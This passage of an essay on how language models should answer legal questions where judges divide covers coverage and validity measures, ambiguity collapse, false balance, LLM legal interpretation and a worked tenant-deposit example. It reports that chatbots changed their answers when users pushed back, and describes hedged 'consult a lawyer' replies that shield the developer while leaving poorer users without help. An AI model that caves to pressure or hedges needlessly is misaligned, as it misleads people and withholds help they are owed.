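Dissents are probably the most valuable of these records for moral questions, because they provide an argument even when the vote share means little. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two measures for a model's list of views. Coverage is the fraction of the views people hold that appear on the list, and validity is the fraction of the views on the list that people hold. If people hold four views and a model lists three, two of which people hold, its coverage is 50% and its validity 67%. A published dissent helps with validity, since at least one trained person endorsed the view it expresses, but it can't show that the list is complete.

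Judge profiles suit the second aim, but the fourteen scores in LePhilBench describe how a justice reads legal texts. A profile might correctly predict that Justice Stewart would uphold the contraceptive ban without showing the user that he thought it was silly. Asking a model for "Stewart's legal view" would be safer than asking for "Stewart's view".

Vote shares fit the third aim only when the population is the court itself. Even then, an accurate total can hide errors about groups within the court. Suppose a court has equal numbers of older and younger judges, and 80% of the older judges but only 20% of the younger ones would allow a treatment to be stopped. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still correctly predict 50% overall.

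It's also uncertain how well training on votes would carry over to moral questions. In Jo's experiments with opinion surveys, the carry-over depended on how closely two topics were related. Rulings on feeding tubes are close in topic to the moral question of when to let someone die, but they answer a different question, and a model that learned to predict them might learn mostly about standards of proof.

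### Whose disagreement counts?

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. These tests can conflict, since a popular view may have little evidence. Someone must also choose the population and decide how large a swath counts as significant. Rawls's burdens of judgment explain why careful people disagree, but they don't supply a threshold either. In practice, the company that builds the model decides through its choice of data, annotators and safety rules.

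*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that a list of acceptable views hides where the views come from, and suggests attaching each one to a social role. This would suit *Cruzan* well, since a parent, a doctor, a state official and a federal judge have different duties to the patient and may disagree partly for that reason. Court files include more roles than the opinions do. For example, the American Medical Association and the US Catholic bishops' conference filed briefs in the case but had no vote.

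Researchers have barely begun to check whose views a model's list includes. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both an aim and a measured human population. Only four tested whether models cover the range of views, and none did so separately by country or social group.

Judges are the right group to study to learn what a court would allow, but they are only one group among many when the question is what is morally right. A model that cites their votes should therefore identify them as judges' votes. A lopsided vote should not by itself decide which views count as reasonable, either. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to let Virginia sterilise a young woman against her will because the state considered her "feeble-minded". The lone dissenter, Justice Pierce Butler, wrote no opinion. A model that relied on this vote would treat the question of forced sterilisation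 as nearly settled, and would find no argument against it in the justices' opinions.

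## How should a model answer a question on which judges divide?

People who ask a chatbot about a contested legal question usually have a decision to make, such as whether to publish, sue or settle. They can't decide from the share of judges on each side alone, but if the answer leaves out the split, they may take a risk they didn't know about.

### Two replies to an editor

Imagine that the newspaper case ended last year with the 5–2 judgment. An editor in the same country now has a hospital letter showing that the mayor, who is standing for re-election, hid a serious illness. The editor asks a chatbot whether a small local paper can print the letter. A falsely confident reply might read:

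> Yes, you can print it. The human rights court has ruled that punishing a newspaper for exposing a politician's hidden illness violates freedom of expression, so no court can fine you.

A better reply would be:

> You would probably win if this went all the way to the human rights court, but it would be much safer to report the illness without printing the letter. Last year the court ruled that fining a newspaper for printing a page of a minister's medical file violated its freedom of expression. That ruling is final, and courts here should follow it, so I'd put your chance of winning at about three in four. The judges would probably be split, as they were last year. Five of the seven thought voters had a right to know about the illness. The other two thought the paper could have told them without printing the page, and the mayor's lawyers will say the same about your letter. I don't know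 how courts here have applied the ruling since, or whether judges would treat a mayor like a minister, so I'd talk to a media lawyer before publishing. If you can't afford one, a press freedom group may help.

The most useful advice in this reply comes from the dissent, which suggests that all seven judges would have protected a report that left the page out.

The "three in four" comes from the vote. Suppose, as the smoothed label does, that every share *s* of the pool was equally likely to favour the newspaper before the vote. After a 5–2 vote, each share gets a weight of s⁵(1 − s)². If *W*(*s*) is the chance that at least four of seven new judges find a violation, the chance of a second win in the same case is

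∫ s⁵(1 − s)² W(s) ds / ∫ s⁵(1 − s)² ds ≈ 0.77, with *s* running from 0 to 1.

The chance was 89% when we knew that exactly 5/7 of the pool favoured the newspaper. It is only 77% here because we have seen only seven judges, and even that is a rough guide because the mayor's case differs from the minister's. On the same assumptions, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the new judges would dissent. The reply gives a number for the ruling and describes the division in words, because a reader could easily confuse two similar percentages.

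### What the confident reply leaves out

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe the fault in the first reply. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the argument people would normally have about what it means. For example, Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked two chatbots whether the Third Amendment, which limits the housing of soldiers in private homes, stops a state governor from moving into someone's house. ChatGPT said no, because a governor isn't a soldier, while Claude said yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government. Each answer depended on an unstated choice between following the amendment's text and following its purpose.

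People also routinely settle on one meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because so many people ask the same few systems and tend to treat the reply as final. A court's interpretation also has a named author and can be appealed, which is seldom true of a chatbot's.

The paper describes risks at three levels. Users may stop thinking a question through, and the power to settle it may pass from judges to the companies that build models. The answer may omit other reasonable readings and present a value judgment as a fact. Across society, one reading may become the default because everyone's model gives it.

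One of the paper's examples is the US tax agency's online assistant, which predates chatbots and asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on the result and learn later that courts disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that such a person may need a brief outline of the disagreement instead.

Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often these harms occur. It accepts that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. One of its remedies is a control that lets users switch between a best guess and a list of alternatives, though such a list can make a settled rule look open. Another is to test a model on several paraphrases of a rule and send a case to a person if the verdicts differ. That works only if verdicts change mainly in borderline cases, and Scher's small test suggested that they may not.

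### A narrow ruling is still the law

American police have had to warn suspects of their right to silence since *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four. An officer may not skip the warning on the ground that four justices dissented. If a ruling's force depended on its margin, people would have to count votes to know their duties, and any judge could weaken a ruling by dissenting from it.

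The margin of a decision is some evidence of how long its rule may last. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Supreme Court overruled two recent precedents, partly because it had decided both by the narrowest of margins over strong dissents. This matters to someone who can take a case to the highest court. Someone who appears before a trial judge next week will lose on the dissent's argument, though it may be worth raising to preserve it for an appeal.

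A ruling can leave the law unclear when a majority agrees on the result but not on the reason. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), lower courts are supposed to follow the narrowest ground that supported the result, but they sometimes disagree about which ground that is. An answer about such a ruling should state that the rule is uncertain.

A question can also be contested nationally but settled for the person asking. In the dispute over immigrants held without bond, courts in Texas must follow the Fifth Circuit, which requires detention, while courts in New York must follow the Second, which doesn't. A detained man's family needs to know the rule where he is held before hearing that the circuits disagree.

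| What the record shows | What the answer should say first |
|---|---|
| The highest court ruled 5–4 and courts still follow the ruling | This is the rule. |
| The user's circuit has ruled, but others disagree | This is the rule here, although the Supreme Court could change it. |
| Other circuits disagree and the user's has not ruled | Courts disagree, and none of these rulings binds the courts here. |
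| A Chamber ruled 5–2 last month | The newspaper won, but the state still has time to ask for a rehearing. |

### Too much room for a dissent

A model can make the opposite mistake, false balance, by giving a weak dissent equal standing. "Some judges think the fine was lawful and others do not" is true of an 8–1 ruling, but most readers would imagine a much more even split. About 93% of the Strasbourg votes in Xu and colleagues' data were unanimous, so a model that added such a sentence to every answer would usually be inventing a disagreement. Chatbots already predict too many party-line splits on the US Supreme Court.

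A model needs more than the vote count to decide how much room to give a dissent. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains by seven votes to one. In 1954 the Court unanimously rejected segregation in public schools, and lawyers now admire the lone dissent in *Plessy*. A model that weighted the two opinions by their votes would favor the one that today's law rejects. A better test is whether judges sitting now would accept the dissent's argument. Good evidence would be that other courts have adopted it, or that new judges keep dissenting on the same ground. A dissent that nobody has repeated in thirty years may deserve one sentence or no mention at all.

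Users' objections can also lead a model to give a falsely balanced answer. When Coan and Surden had ChatGPT and Claude decide Supreme Court cases on abortion and affirmative action, then gave them standard counterarguments, both models consistently changed their answers. The models were from 2024, but the risk is a good reason to base answers on recorded votes and later rulings, which don't change when a user objects.

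### Should a model answer at all?

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that judges should not yet rely on language models to interpret legal texts. They describe two problems, a reliability gap and an epistemic gap.

Grimmelman and colleagues' best example of the reliability gap is a Florida divorce. A wife filed for divorce, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later. Under the couple's prenuptial agreement, millions of dollars depended on which filing ended the marriage. Arbel and Hoffman found that an OpenAI model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. When Grimmelman and colleagues asked a later version the same question, it favoured the first by more than 2 to 1.

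The later version's answer also depended on how its sentence began. In "the … filing", the model was twice as likely to write "first" as "second", but in "the date of the … filing", it was five times as likely to write "second" as "first". When the researchers offered the two dates as options A and B, the model nearly always chose A, whichever date that was. These models are several generations old, and newer ones seem to be more consistent.

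Better models won't necessarily close the epistemic gap, the lack of proof that a model's answer measures legal meaning. Nobody has an answer key for legal meaning, so even a perfectly stable answer could measure something else. Arbel and Hoffman reply that the hidden terms in their contract experiment were an answer key, and that the models did well enough for courts to treat their predictions as ordinary evidence, which the other side may contest. They also think models can help judges see a range of possible outcomes and check their own overconfidence.

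Users can't assume that a model's measured uncertainty will show when to distrust it. In the divorce case, the first model gave "second" a probability of about 95%, which a user would have found reassuring, but the next version reversed the answer. Comparing several wordings and versions would have exposed the problem. For a model's percentages to serve as a warning, someone also has to check them against known outcomes.

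Judges' votes provide known outcomes for testing a model's estimates of how judges divide. Grimmelman and colleagues accept that researchers can measure how closely a model tracks judges' opinions, and they do not object to uses that experiments have validated. Their argument is therefore much stronger against using a model to tell the editor what freedom of expression means than against using one to estimate how many judges would protect the letter. But no published model has been shown to estimate such splits well, so for now the reply should rely on the recorded 5–2 vote, which the editor can look up.

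They also approve of using models to write counterarguments, but warn that a model may argue one side more persuasively for arbitrary reasons, so the side that reads better isn't necessarily the stronger one. The same warning applies to any answer that gives both sides.

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines for their models, and the better reply to the editor seems consistent with both. *Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. According to a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Claude "should err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions". Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's instructions in late 2025 also asked it to use neutral terms and to be able to "pass the Ideological Turing Test". Passing means stating a view so well that its supporters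 would take the speaker for one of their own, which is a good standard for describing a dissent.

OpenAI announced its current guidelines on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. In early 2025, OpenAI asked for thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, "without promoting any particular agenda". It probably still has that aim, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to an older one in philosophy and practice.

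Balance is a sensible aim when someone asks whether abortion is wrong, but someone who asks whether abortion is legal where she lives needs the rule in force rather than a balance of views. Many legal questions are also political, so a model has to work out which kind of answer the user wants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness on Anthropic's own test and GPT-5 scored 89%, but a model could treat both sides courteously and still misreport how many judges are on each.

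The guidelines' terms are also open to interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study in which several models applied Anthropic's constitutional rules to the same scenarios. The models' answers about what counted as benefiting humanity differed in 85% of the scenarios.

### How readers respond to doubt

An honest statement of doubt helps only if people act on it sensibly. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Readers may therefore pay less attention to "the law is unclear" than to "I don't know", although the first may matter more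 to their case.

People do seem to pay attention to a count of others' opinions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, learning how Reddit users had divided made participants more likely to change or doubt their verdicts. That could be a problem if readers treat a 5–2 vote as a reason to doubt a binding rule.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. The better reply to the editor is several times as long as the bad one, so some readers might trust it more because of its length. None of these experiments tested lawyers or judges, or told people how a court had voted.

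### Who pays for a hedged answer?

The advice "Courts disagree, so consult a lawyer" may leave someone who can't afford a lawyer with no answer, though it is harmless for someone who has one.

Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's $3,000 deposit. If the tenant sues, she would represent herself and pay a $100 filing fee, which she won't get back. The landlord's lawyer would cost $5,000. The table shows what she would gain or lose on average by suing, leaving out her time and worry.

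| Chance of winning | If each side pays its own costs | If the loser pays the winner's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | gains $2,000 | gains $500 |
| 50% | gains $1,400 | loses $1,100 |
| 30% | gains $800 | loses $2,700 |

If each side pays its own costs, suing is worthwhile in every row, so she doesn't need a precise estimate of the odds. A vague warning that judges disagree could cost her $2,000 if it puts her off suing. If the loser pays, whether she should sue depends on the odds, and a confident but wrong answer could cost her more than the deposit. The model should find out which rule applies before it describes how judges divide.

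The company that built the model suffers little from either harm, and a hedged answer protects it from blame if the tenant loses. A richer tenant would take the same reply to a lawyer, who could correct a mistake or turn a vague answer into a plan. Grimmelman and colleagues raise a related worry that if courts use models and the parties need technical experts to predict the models' answers, poorer parties will be at a further disadvantage.

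A hedged answer to someone without a lawyer should therefore include a next step she can take alone and its deadline. An application to the Strasbourg court, for example, must arrive within four months of the final national decision. An applicant who misses that deadline because she is unsure whether the judges would divide loses the chance to have them decide her case.
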